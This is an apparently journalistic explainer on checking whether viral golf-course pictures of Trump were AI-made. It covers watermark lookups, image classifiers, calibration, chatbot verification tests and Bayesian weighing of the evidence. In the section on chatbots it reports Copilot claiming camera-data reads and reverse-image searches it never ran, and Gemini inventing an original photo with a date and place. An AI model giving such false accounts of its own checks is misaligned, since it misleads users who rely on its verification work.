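An unmarked copy proves very little if it is worse than the marked one, because damaging a marked picture could produce the same result. The blurred September copy, for example, had less detail than the marked one. Khanna's copy was at least as clear as the marked one and lacked its distortions, so it could plausibly be the source.

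An investigator who has two versions of a photo can resize one to match the other, lay it on top and switch back and forth between them. Anything that has changed will seem to jump. If only a few picture frames have changed, the person who posted the photo probably did what they said. In the Xi photo, this comparison shows changes to Trump's pose, his glove and the plane, which go far beyond retouching.

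The edges of the two versions can show which came first. If a blurred copy includes a tree that lies outside the frame of the sharp copy, it can't have come from that sharp copy unless someone used AI to extend the scene. Shrinking the sharp copy is another test. If someone made the blurred copy by reducing the sharp one, the two should then match almost exactly. If an AI tool made the sharp copy from the blurred one, there will probably be small mismatches in places such as hands and faces, where the tool had to fill in missing detail. Compression can make these cases hard to tell apart, so a near match is suggestive at best.

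The last step is to look for other photos of the same moment. An altered picture in May gave Trump thin, dishevelled hair. *Image Does NOT Show Trump's Actual Hair* (Thompson, 2026) identified the source as an Associated Press photo from an event in the White House Rose Garden. The original showed that the event was real and exactly what someone had changed.

Comparing a photo with genuine ones can also expose a false kiss. In July 2025, a Threads user shared a picture of Trump kissing a young model, saying that they knew how to edit photos and that this probably wasn't an edit. Malashenko (2025), in *Photo Of Trump Kissing Elite Model Look Participant Is NOT Authentic*, compared it with genuine photos in a Guardian article and found that the background and another woman's outfit didn't match.

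Real photos of an event don't prove everything that a similar picture shows. A picture that went viral in June 2026 shows the French first lady, Brigitte Macron, pulling away as Trump tries to kiss her at Versailles. Malashenko (2026), in *FAKE Viral Image Of Brigitte Macron Pulling Away From Trump*, found that it was loosely based on real photos of the occasion and probably made with the help of AI, and that the account that first posted it had labelled it satire. Someone who confirmed only that Trump and Brigitte Macron had been at Versailles might have believed that the attempted kiss was real too.

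### The November and December pictures

No one has come forward with an original of the November golf-course pictures. Khanna and Reingold were both named people who could answer questions about their photos, and Khanna produced an unmarked copy in less than a day. The golf-course pictures came from an anonymous website and from social media accounts that may only have passed them on. By 5 December, nine days after they appeared, no photographer had claimed them.

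The fact that no one has produced an original file means more here than it would for a family photo. A genuine picture of the president kissing a woman on a golf course would be worth a lot of money to a photographer, who would need the original to sell it. Some people would stay quiet to protect their job or club membership, but the longer the pictures circulate without an original, the less likely it seems that one exists.

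No unmarked copy of the November pictures has turned up either. Every copy, sharp or pixelated, for which Lead Stories or Novak published a result has the mark. The published tests therefore give believers nothing like the unmarked blurred copy from September, which they could cite to argue that the AI tool was used later.

This is slightly weaker than it sounds, because neither outlet reported a systematic search and a few tests can't cover every copy online. The earliest pixelated copy would be the best one to test next.

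Unlike the September case, the USAtoss article has three pictures of what is supposed to be one golf lesson, which can be compared region by region. Trump's hat, shoes and belt should be the same in all of them, and so should the woman's clothes and jewellery. The trees and bunkers should also fit together as the camera moves. If the woman's collar changes shape between pictures supposedly taken minutes apart, it is hard to argue that the lesson was real. A complete match is much weaker evidence that it was, because a user can give a generator one picture and ask for more of the same scene.

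Cropping the woman out and running a reverse-image search on Trump alone could also help. If he appears in the same pose in an old agency photo, the picture is an edit of a real photo of Trump, and the embrace is false. A search like that might have identified the picture of Trump walking with John F. Kennedy Jr. as an edit, since the original shows Trump by himself.

The pictures are much more likely to be AI-generated, or edited to create the embrace, than lightly retouched. The watermark could have come from a harmless edit, such as brightening or sharpening, that left both people in their original positions, but that would require a real photograph, and there is no sign of one. A copy without the watermark, with legible text on the hat and more detail than the versions now online, would be a good reason to reconsider.

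## Why some detectors and chatbots called the photos real

People who defended the golf-course pictures had no original to show, but they could cite two websites. ZeroGPT gave a result of "93% real" when Novak tried it, and imagedetector.com also rated the picture real, with "high" confidence. However, SynthID.com found OpenAI's watermark in the same images.

These results can differ because SynthID.com looks for a watermark, while the other two sites run AI-image classifiers, which don't. The watermark check can also be wrong. Google updated it in October after Full Fact (2026) reported that it had flagged five politicians' images as AI-made or AI-edited, though the people who posted them said they weren't. But the classifiers have a much worse record on pictures like these, and ZeroGPT is among the first Google results for anyone who wants to check an image.

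### Two websites, one supplier

The second "real" adds less evidence than it seems to, because both detectors appear to rely on TruthScan, a company that sells deepfake detection. In January, ZeroGPT (2026) announced that its image detector would run on TruthScan's software. Free users get a limited version, and paying customers get "greater accuracy". TruthScan also bought imagedetector.com. According to SalesTechStar's *TruthScan Acquires Imagedetector.com*, the site would from then on use only TruthScan's basic model.

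The two sites may therefore have run the same model, or two closely related ones, on Novak's pictures. If so, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement would be little more evidence than a single result. Nobody has confirmed which models the sites were using that day. Novak also doesn't say whether he used the free versions, or whether he uploaded the sharp copy or the pixelated one.

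### How a classifier arrives at a score

To build a classifier, developers collect thousands of images and label each one as a photo or as AI-generated. The program converts an image's pixels into a single number and compares that number with the label. It then adjusts its internal settings slightly so that the same image would produce a number closer to the label. Over many rounds, it learns whatever differences separate the two groups, without developers specifying them.

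In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built two classifiers of this kind to compare with existing ones. They took a network that another team had trained on general images, added a small unit that outputs one number, and trained the whole model on three labelled collections. One classifier, PE-518, first resizes every picture to 518 by 518 pixels.

Many classifiers convert that number, $z$, into a score between 0 and 1:

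$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The score ranges from 0 ("photo") to 1 ("AI"). A $z$ of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a $z$ of −2.6 gives about 0.07, which a website could display as "93% real". ZeroGPT's announcement doesn't explain how ZeroGPT calculates its percentage, but the site could plausibly do it this way.

The last step is to compare the picture's score with a threshold, as a watermark detector also does. Yu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, so a picture that scored 0.51 counted as AI and one that scored 0.49 counted as real.

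Some of the traces that classifiers learn come from how generators build pictures. Stable Diffusion, for example, expands a compressed version of the picture to full size, which can leave faint regularities between neighbouring pixels that a camera wouldn't produce. Some detectors test for this directly by compressing and expanding a picture in the same way and measuring how much it changes. A picture made by that process should change less than a photo.

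A classifier can also learn differences between its training images that have nothing to do with AI. If the photos are JPEG files and the AI images are uncompressed, it may learn that compressed pictures are real. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) describes this compression bias in GenImage, a widely used dataset, and corrects for it by compressing the generated images as well. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports a shortcut in the metadata of another dataset, Chameleon. A classifier with the compression bias would tend to accept any fake that had been posted on X or Instagram, because both compress images.

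### Why compressed copies and new generators cause mistakes

When a platform saves a picture as a JPEG, it divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then stores the fine patterns roughly or drops them. People hardly notice the loss, but *DailyBench* (2026) and *RA-Det* (2026) point out that those fine patterns contain many of the traces that detectors look for. Blurring and shrinking have a similar effect because they average neighbouring pixels together. Bellingcat's *Testing AI or Not* (2023) quoted the founder of the detection company Hive as saying that resizing a picture loses the signal a detector needs.

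*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) tested detectors on 800 photos and 700 fakes from seven generators, before and after JPEG compression. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen photo, where guessing would give 0.5. One version of the compress-and-expand test scored 0.825 on the original files, 0.794 after moderate compression and 0.776 after heavier compression. A second version, which measured the change in the picture differently, rose from 0.740 to 0.762 with compression. The effect of compression is therefore hard to predict for a tool that nobody has tested on compressed files.

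*TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on posters, screenshots and similar images made with GPT-Image-2, a recent OpenAI generator. JPEG compression also hurt the best of these detectors, more than the other kinds of degradation did.

Classifiers also have trouble with images from generators they weren't trained on. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that existing detectors did worse on images from GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 than on older material. Detection companies respond with updates, as TruthScan (2025) did last December for what was then Google's newest image model. Each update arrives some time after the generator does, and some websites may keep running older or cheaper versions of a detector for longer.

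The golf-course pictures had apparently been through an OpenAI tool no earlier than May 2026, and most people saw copies that a platform had compressed. Either could explain ZeroGPT's mistake, and so could the limits of a free version. We can't tell which it was without TruthScan's training data or a repeat test on several copies.

### Results on fakes that really circulated

The benchmark by Yu and colleagues is the closest match to this case, because they collected its 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images by following news events and false claims. Of these, 131 came from Lead Stories and 49 from Snopes. The benchmark also includes 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects for comparison. People checked the evidence for every label, and the researchers did not use AI detectors to choose the images.

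They ran ten classifiers on this set and on eight older sets. The table shows five of the classifiers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real photos accepted as real, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Classifier | Balanced accuracy, mean of eight older tests | Balanced accuracy, circulating images | Fakes caught | Photos wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
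| PE-518 | 95.0% | 60.6% | 22.8% | 1.7% |
| OmniAID | 90.9% | 62.5% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| B-Free | 86.9% | 66.6% | 36.3% | 3.1% |
| DDA | 85.1% | 64.6% | 37.7% | 8.5% |
| PGC | 76.2% | 50.5% | 15.5% | 14.6% |

All ten did worse on the circulating images than on the older tests. On average, they caught 28 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the photos, which means they called 72 per cent of the fakes and 88 per cent of the photos real. A typical one of the ten is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to call a photo real as to call a fake real, so its "real" verdict is almost no evidence that an image is a photo.

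Changing the threshold for calling an image fake wouldn't fix these detectors. PE-518's AUROC fell from an average of 98.6 per cent on the older tests to 56.6 per cent, which means it scored fakes higher than real photos only slightly more often than chance.

This benchmark is harder than most, partly because it includes small edits to genuine photos. Yu and colleagues also had the original photograph for 20 edited pictures, and in 17 of those pairs, most of the systems they tested accepted both versions as real. The benchmark doesn't include ZeroGPT or any other commercial website, so its figures may not apply to them.

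Broader tests also show large differences between tools. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 freely available methods on 2.6 million images from 291 generators. The best method was 75.0 per cent accurate and the worst 37.5 per cent.

### How ZeroGPT did in an independent test

ZeroGPT did much better in the only independent test of its image detector known by 5 December. NewsGuard's *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) used 15 news photographs from the war between the United States and Iran, and two altered copies of each made with ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. One copy had better lighting and a blurred background, and the other had a change that gave the picture a false meaning, such as smoke rising from a nuclear facility.

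ZeroGPT flagged 14 of the 15 heavily altered pictures, 12 of the 15 lightly retouched ones and three of the 15 untouched photographs. Its main weakness in that test was calling real pictures fake, the opposite of what happened with the golf-course pictures. Its chief executive, Rawad Baroud, told NewsGuard that compression, resizing and blur can cause such false alarms.

The test has three important limits for this case. The sample of 15 pictures is so small that a tool that catches only 70 per cent of such fakes would still get 14 or 15 right in about one of every 28 tests this size. The altered copies apparently came straight from the AI tools, without being posted on social media first. They also all began as photographs, so the test doesn't show how ZeroGPT handles a scene generated entirely by AI.

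The watermark and ZeroGPT would both be right if the picture was a real photo slightly brightened in ChatGPT. But ZeroGPT called only three of the 15 lightly retouched photos real, along with one of the heavy fakes. Its verdict would therefore have been unusual for either kind of image, and the difference between three and one is too small to support either explanation.

A search found no independent test of imagedetector.com. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports on over 1,000 scans by more than a dozen other detectors and chatbots. These tools recognized real images better than fake ones. Most missed AI edits to real photos, though many caught a simple ChatGPT-generated picture of two people laughing.

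NewsGuard's five tools also gave conflicting results for 35 of the 45 pictures: at least one labeled the image real while another labeled it AI. Anyone who wants a particular answer can usually find it by trying a few websites, then post only that result.

### Why "93% real" doesn't mean a 93 per cent chance

Jon Gillham, who runs the detection company Originality.ai, compared such scores to weather forecasts in an interview for *How Much Should You Trust AI Detection Tools?* (Wright, 2026). The comparison is useful because forecasts can be checked. Forecasts of a 70 per cent chance of rain are calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days they cover. Likewise, a detector's "93% real" scores are calibrated if about 93 of every 100 pictures that receive them are photos.

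The training doesn't guarantee this. The table below shows how a detector might perform on 1,000 photos and 1,000 AI images whose origin is known. **All the numbers are invented** and don't reflect ZeroGPT's real performance.

| "Real" score shown | Average score | Photos | AI images | Share that are photos |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–20% | 10% | 80 | 320 | 20% |
| 20–40% | 30% | 40 | 60 | 40% |
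| 40–60% | 50% | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 60–80% | 70% | 180 | 120 | 60% |
| 80–100% | 93% | 660 | 440 | 60% |

The pictures in the bottom row have an average "real" score of 93 per cent, but only 60 per cent of them are photos. The detector gives high scores to most photos, but also to 440 of the 1,000 fakes.

What a score means also depends on the mix of pictures people upload. Suppose they mostly upload suspicious ones, so only 200 in every 1,000 are photos. At the same rates, 132 photos and 352 fakes would be in the bottom row, and a picture there would have a 27 per cent chance of being a photo. A detector that was perfectly calibrated on an even mix could therefore mislead people about viral pictures.

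To check calibration, a tester needs pictures of known origin that resemble the ones people will upload, including compressed copies. The tester groups them by score, as in the table, and compares the average score in each group with the share that are really photos. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which *SnapJudge* (2026) calculates for a detector of AI-written text:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert y_b-x_b\rvert$$

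Here $B$ is the number of groups, $N$ is the total number of items, and $n_b$ is the number of items in group $b$. For each group, $x_b$ is the average score and $y_b$ is the share of items that belong to the class in question. For the invented table, the result is about 0.23, so the scores are off by about 23 percentage points on average. The bottom row accounts for about four-fifths of that error.

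A detector that does well under some conditions may do worse under others. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), the calibration error roughly doubled from one kind of test to another, and a threshold chosen for the first needed adjusting for the second. Developers can adjust the scores afterwards, as *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) proposes for nine existing detectors. But if a detector gives fakes and photos similar scores, a sound adjustment can only move them all towards "don't know".

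Very confident scores can be completely wrong. Around March 2026, X users shared a result from the detector Hive that rated a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café as 96.9 per cent likely to be AI. They cited the score to claim that he was dead. Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit had blurred the background and caused the error.

NewsGuard reports that ZeroGPT doesn't disclose the accuracy of its image detector, so users have no way to interpret its 93 per cent figure. They could run a small check by posting twenty of their own photos and twenty ChatGPT pictures on X, which compresses images, then downloading the copies and uploading them to ZeroGPT. Forty pictures are too few to measure calibration properly, but they would show whether the site calls most compressed fakes real.

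### A chatbot's opinion and a watermark lookup

Many people ask a chatbot instead. In September, Novak asked Claude about the sharp version of the earlier Trump picture, the one with six fingers on the woman's hand. Claude's answer leaned towards the photo being real, citing the lighting and the natural blur of the background, and described the hands and fingers as "anatomically consistent". Copilot and ChatGPT gave similar answers.

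A chatbot converts the picture into numbers, combines them with the question, and generates an answer a few letters or a word at a time. Its training included a lot of writing about photographs, so it can make expert-sounding remarks about shadows and depth of field without having counted the fingers in the picture.

A watermark lookup differs from a chatbot's opinion because a separate program, SynthID's decoder, produces the result and the chatbot only reports it. Gemini's answer in September combined a lookup, which found no SynthID watermark, with an opinion that the picture might be AI-generated anyway.

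The mixture can be confusing, as Novak found in October. Besides his Grok picture of Trump, Ken Paxton and Grimace on a golf course, he had made one with Google's own tools. Gemini correctly described the Google picture as "artificially generated or edited", but added that the original photograph, without Grimace, was taken in March 2024 at Trump International Golf Club in West Palm Beach.

There was no original photo. When Novak asked for it, Gemini linked to a Facebook post that showed the two men shaking hands. The first part of its answer may have come from a lookup, though Novak doesn't establish that. The phrase "generated or edited" leaves open the possibility of an earlier photo, and Gemini described one, giving a date and a place.

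The same mistake could do harm with the November pictures, which supposedly come from the same club. Someone who believes they are real could present such an answer as proof that an unedited photo of the kiss exists. SynthID.com and OpenAI's verification page are safer because they give a result without adding a story about the picture.

Novak also asked Grok about the picture Grok had generated. Grok correctly answered that it was "almost certainly" from an image generator, and suggested Flux or Midjourney without mentioning itself. But Grok had called a fake picture of Elon Musk at a state dinner authentic, while Copilot found too little evidence to decide.

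### How chatbots have done in larger tests

CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes a 2025 test in which the Tow Center at Columbia University showed seven chatbots ten genuine news photographs. The chatbots were two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Each called at least one real photo AI-generated, and the older ChatGPT did so for six. Sometimes a chatbot accepted a screenshot of a photo but rejected the downloaded file, or the other way round.

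The researchers also asked the chatbots who took each photo, where and when. Only 14 of 280 answers got all three right. Most of the chatbots seemed to describe the picture in words and then search for those words, which is a poor way to find a particular photo. One confused an earthquake-damaged kitchen in Morocco with a shelled kitchen in Ukraine because both had a partly collapsed ceiling.

Copilot claimed to have done checks that it hadn't. For a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar, it reported reading the camera data, but the uploaded file was a screenshot and contained none. It also reported running three reverse-image searches, and concluded that John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

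Over five months from February 2026, Full Fact asked ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) about false claims. It recorded 39 major errors, and in many of them a model called an AI-generated picture real. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers, so readers can't calculate an error rate. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer channel instead of the normal ChatGPT, and links to posts instead of the image files. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when the company retested them.

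Some of the chatbots gave corrected answers after Full Fact published its articles, often citing them. Anyone who asks a chatbot about the golf-course pictures now may likewise get a correct answer that comes from Schenk or Novak. That answer would help the reader find their work, but it wouldn't be independent evidence about the pictures.

Newer models do better when they receive the image itself. Yu and colleagues tested eight of them in their benchmark, without web links or search results. On average, the models beat the specialized classifiers, catching 52 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagging 6 per cent of the real photos. Gemini-3.8-Flash did best, catching 60 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagging 1.6 per cent of the real photos. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol caught 40.5 per cent and wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent.

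The models succeed partly by reading the post around the picture. For 126 of the fakes, Yu and colleagues also had a version that included captions, logos and other surroundings. GPT-5.6-sol caught 62 per cent of those fakes in the full version but only 34 per cent after cropping. In one case it rejected a fake train scene because of a visible watermark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted the same scene without the watermark. The models can also draw on information about events. Kimi-K3, for example, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. Some of the fakes may also have been in the models' training data, which would inflate their results.

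Results also vary with the generator. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), which used AI-generated faces, GPT-5.2 had the best average accuracy at 78.8 per cent, but the six models tested recognized pictures made by Gemini 3 only 50.4 per cent of the time. People have similar difficulty, spotting images from models released since 2025 54 per cent of the time, according to Das in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*.

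Some chatbots call nearly everything real. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 accepted more than 99 per cent of genuine clips but flagged at most 4.4 per cent of the fakes. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) also found that ChatGPT failed to identify Sora videos without a visible watermark 92.5 per cent of the time. Both studies tested videos, and still pictures may be easier. But a model with these error rates would call a fake real almost as often as a genuine recording, so an answer of "real" is almost no evidence that something is genuine.

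### When a classifier result is worth having

The best argument for classifiers is that they can catch fakes that have no SynthID watermark, such as Grok's. Five of the 15 heavily altered pictures in NewsGuard's test came from Grok. ZeroGPT missed only one of the 15, so it must have caught at least four of those five, and another tool, AI or Not, caught all five. The same argument applies to pictures from generators that people run on their own computers, which may add no watermark.

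Classifiers can also be very accurate on material similar to their training data. One detector in *DailyBench* was nearly perfect on pictures from GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, as long as they were only lightly compressed.

A "fake" result can be useful, but only from a tool with a low, published false-alarm rate. In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, B-Free flagged 36 per cent of the fakes and 3 per cent of the real photos, so it was about twelve times as likely to flag a fake as a real photo. PGC flagged both at almost the same rate, so its "fake" results were worthless. A user who sees only the word "fake" on a website can't tell which kind of tool produced it.

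A detector's result depends as much on the copy of the photo as on the detector itself. The best copy to test is the largest one available, without captions or a frame. Cropping away the surroundings helped eight of the ten classifiers in that benchmark. One of them, AIDE, caught 35 per cent of the affected fakes after cropping, up from 12 per cent.

A classifier adds little for the November pictures, because the watermark already shows that they went through OpenAI's tools. For the blurred September copies in which detectors found no watermark, a "real" result would be very weak evidence that the picture is real, because blur destroys the traces that classifiers depend on. Classifiers are most useful for a sharp, fresh picture from a generator that never adds a watermark.

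## Weighing the evidence and wording the verdict

Two outlets found OpenAI's watermark in the golf-course pictures, two websites called the pictures real, and no reliable source has reported the scene. These results deserve different weights, because some could easily turn up whether or not the kiss happened. A result is strong evidence only if it is much more likely under one explanation than under the others.

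### Three explanations

The question most people are asking is whether Trump kissed this woman, so the explanations to compare are these:

- **An invented scene.** The embrace never happened. An AI model may have generated the whole picture, or someone may have used AI to add a woman to a genuine photo of Trump.
- **A real photo edited with AI.** A camera recorded the embrace, and someone later brightened, sharpened or retouched the photo.
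- **A real, untouched photo.** A camera recorded the embrace, and no AI tool has handled the file.

This leaves out some rarer possibilities, such as a photo of a Trump impersonator.

### A worked example

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for combining evidence. Start with a weight for each explanation, multiply it by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true, and rescale the results so that they add up to 100 per cent:

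$$P(H_i\mid E)=\frac{P(H_i)\,P(E\mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E\mid H_j)}$$

Here $H_i$ is one of the explanations and $E$ is the evidence.

Suppose someone starts by giving a 50 per cent chance that the scene is invented, 5 per cent that the photo is edited and 45 per cent that it is untouched. These are illustrative figures that nobody has measured. In Google DeepMind's own tests of SynthID, the detector found 99.98 per cent of watermarks and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of unmarked images. For simplicity, this example assumes that anyone who used AI to invent or edit the picture used a tool that adds the watermark.

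For the invented scene, 0.50 × 0.9998 is 0.4999. For the edited photo, 0.05 × 0.9998 is about 0.05, and for the untouched photo, 0.45 × 0.001 is 0.00045. Dividing each product by the total, about 0.5503, gives the third row of the table. The last two rows repeat the calculation for the lack of corroboration, using two more illustrative figures.

| | Invented scene | Real photo, edited with AI | Real photo, untouched |
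|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting weight | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Chance of a watermark match | 99.98% | 99.98% | 0.1% |
| Weight after the match | 90.8% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of no corroboration | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight after both | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% |

The watermark almost rules out an untouched photo. It doesn't help distinguish an invented scene from an edited photo, because both would have the mark, so the invented scene remains ten times as likely as the edited photo, as it was before the test. The lack of corroboration then raises that ratio to 95 to 1.

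If the scene was invented, the chance of finding no corroboration is 95 per cent rather than 100, because people sometimes back up a fake with false evidence, such as a second forged picture or a made-up witness.

### Which conclusions survive other starting weights

Someone who trusts the pictures more would start elsewhere. Each cell below lists the weights in the same order: invented, edited, untouched.

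| Starting weights | After the watermark | After missing corroboration too |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 5 / 45% | 90.8 / 9.1 / 0.1% | 99.0 / 1.0 / under 0.1% |
| 20 / 10 / 70% | 66.5 / 33.3 / 0.2% | 95.0 / 5.0 / under 0.1% |
| 5 / 5 / 90% | 49.6 / 49.6 / 0.9% | 90.3 / 9.5 / 0.2% |
| 10 / 45 / 45% | 18.2 / 81.8 / 0.1% | 67.8 / 32.1 / under 0.1% |

The probability that the photo is untouched ends up below 1 per cent in every row, even when it starts at 90. Even if the public website's detector wrongly flagged 5 per cent of unmarked pictures, fifty times the rate in the table, the watermark test alone would still lower that probability from 45 per cent to about 4.

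It is less certain whether the pictures show an invented scene or are edited photos. With these figures, the two explanations would end up equally likely only if a person started out thinking an edited photo was 9.5 times as likely as an invented scene. That would be an odd assumption for pictures from an anonymous website, but the arithmetic doesn't rule it out.

The weakest number is the 10 per cent chance that a real kiss would leave no other trace. If that chance were 50 per cent, the probability that the scene in the first example was invented would be 95 per cent instead of 99. If it were 80 per cent, the probability would be 92 per cent.

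The same calculation can include other evidence. In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, a typical classifier was about 1.2 times as likely to label a real photo real as to label a fake one real. If ZeroGPT's "93% real" result deserves the same weight, it lowers the final figure from 99.0 to 98.7 per cent. The second website's result changes the figure even less if the site ran the same software.

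Multiplying is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Schenk got a watermark match for each of the three USAtoss pictures, but whatever caused a false match in one could have caused it in the others, so the chance that all three are wrong isn't 0.1 per cent cubed. Likewise, someone who chose a starting weight of 50 per cent because nobody had seen the kiss can't count the lack of witnesses again later.

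### What a president's golf leaves behind

A lack of corroboration matters more for a photo of a president, because security staff stay close to presidents and journalists follow them around. It means little for most private photos, such as one of a couple kissing on an empty beach, where nobody would expect witnesses.

The journalists work as a press pool, a small rotating group that reports on behalf of the rest. Action News Jax's *What is the White House press pool, and how does it work?* (2026) describes its job as documenting the president's day-to-day activities. The record of a working day can be extremely detailed. pp.tools' *Pool Reports*, an unofficial archive, has a dozen reports from Friday 20 November 2026. They record the minute when a military band began tuning up, when a noise came from a nearby construction site, and when Trump entered the Oval Office (4:29 p.m.).

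On Trump's golf days, though, the pool reports give the times his motorcade moved but can't show what he did in between. The American Presidency Project's *Pool Reports of November 15, 2025* (2025) covers a day he spent at the same West Palm Beach club. The pool reached a waiting area at 9:21 a.m. and followed his motorcade out at 3:55 p.m., and the reporter wrote, "Pool did not lay eyes on POTUS." Eleven days later, he was at his course for just over six hours, according to another set of reports from The American Presidency Project (2025).

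The official record has even less. The *Digest of Other White House Announcements* (govinfo, 2026) covers Trump's visit to the club on 1 January 2026 in one line and doesn't mention who was with him.

The press pool is also the subject of a legal dispute. In October, CNN, MSNOW and Politico told a court that the White House was still excluding them despite a judge's orders, according to PBS News' *CNN, MSNOW and Politico ask court to make Trump access order permanent* (2026). *White House Again Bars CNN From Press Pool* (Katz, 2026) reported that the White House excluded CNN again on 5 November, when it was due to serve. The pool still operates, and an AFP journalist covered the Thanksgiving dinner for it, but the White House has a say in which journalists attend.

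So the press's silence is weak evidence about whether a kiss happened on the fairway. Any argument from silence has to depend mostly on the people inside the gates: agents, aides, caddies, club staff and other golfers. Many of them have jobs that require discretion. The club is private enough that Trump and Vice President JD Vance met there in January to discuss the coming strikes on Venezuela, according to the Associated Press report *Vance joins Trump for a rare round of golf in Florida* (WDBO, 2026).

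News from the club does get out, though. On Sunday 29 November, Vance made an unannounced trip to play there with Trump, and The Washington Post reported it the same day, as quoted in Political Wire's *Vance Flies to Palm Beach for Round of Golf with Trump* (2026). The photograph with the Associated Press story shows a Secret Service agent outside the club entrance but no golfers, which illustrates both press access and its limits.

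The chance that a real embrace would leave no other trace is therefore probably higher than 10 per cent, and perhaps much higher for a brief kiss. Fifty per cent seems a fairer figure to test, and it still leaves the probability that the scene was invented at about 95 per cent.

### Trump's movements over Thanksgiving

Trump's known schedule narrows the time in which anyone could have taken the pictures. On Tuesday 24 November he was at the White House to pardon two turkeys, as That Noisy Trump's *Day 674* (2026) records. By the next morning he was in Florida. In *Trump tries to rebrand Mar-a-Lago as the “Southern White House”*, a commentary critical of Trump that draws on pool reports, Reese (2026) writes that security staff screened the reporters and loaded them into vans for the golf course before they learned that the trip was off, apparently because of heavy rain. The only thing left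 on his schedule that day was a private meeting with Mark Rutte, the head of NATO.

The earliest post on X with a known time went up at 4:11 p.m. on Thanksgiving Day, Thursday 26 November. If the pictures show this visit to Florida, somebody almost certainly took them earlier that day and had them online within hours.

Whether he played golf that day is still unknown. No full set of pool reports for 26 to 28 November had been found by 5 December, nor had a published schedule that would fill the gap. A log showing that the motorcade never left Mar-a-Lago before 4:11 p.m. would rule out the USAtoss story, but one showing six hours at the club would only make it possible. Weather records could also help, because the bright sun and hard shadows in the pictures would be difficult to explain if the course was under cloud all day.

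Harp's whereabouts don't help much, because her job takes her wherever Trump goes. But *Trump’s Eyebrow-Raising Mar-a-Lago Thanksgiving Guest List Exposed* (Kimmins, 2026) names several other aides who were due to be there, so there are more possible witnesses.

The golf course setting doesn't show whether the photos are real, because Trump golfs so frequently that a forger who chose that setting would often match his real movements by luck. The unofficial Donald Trump Golf Tracker (2026) had counted 136 days with a confirmed round in the first 600 days of his term, or about one day in 4.4. It also lists a confirmed round at his course in Doonbeg, Ireland, on 12 September, two days before the earlier fake appeared. The X user who asked whether that picture showed the Irish course "over the weekend" had the president's location right, but the picture was still almost certainly a fake.

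### Why a denial barely helps

The White House called the September picture fake and is not known to have commented on the November ones. Both the denial and the apparent silence are weak evidence of whether the pictures are real.

Suppose the White House would deny 99 of every 100 fake pictures like this and 95 of every 100 real ones. Both numbers are made up, but they seem roughly right, since a politician embarrassed by a real photo has good reason to deny it. In the worked example, a denial would then raise the probability of an invented scene from 90.8 per cent after the watermark test to 91.2 per cent.

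An admission would outweigh almost all other evidence, because hardly anyone would confess to a kiss that never happened. A denial can also be useful if it includes a claim people can check. "The president did not leave Mar-a-Lago on Thursday" would be much better evidence than "this is clearly a fake photo", because a pool reporter could contradict it.

### The liar's dividend

Denials also deserve less weight because, as fakes become common, a person caught in a genuine photo can call it fake and hope to be believed. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend in their work on deepfakes. An Associated Press article carried by Sentinel Colorado describes blaming AI as an increasingly popular strategy among politicians and notes that one attraction is that AI can't leak or sue.

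The best-known test of whether this works is a set of five survey experiments by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, which the American Political Science Review published in 2025. More than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real scandals involving politicians, each with a made-up response from the politician. Some responses falsely dismissed the report as misinformation, either by playing on how hard it is to know what is true or by rallying supporters against opponents and the media. The researchers compared these with other responses, including an apology and silence.

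Calling the scandal fake raised support for the politician when people had only read about it, even among people from the other party. Support rose more than it did after an apology or silence. The claim mostly failed when people had seen the scandal on video.

It is hard to judge how far this applies to a photograph. A photograph is more vivid than a written report but easier to fake than a video, and people know that. The fieldwork also predates the current image generators, so video may offer less protection now than it did then.

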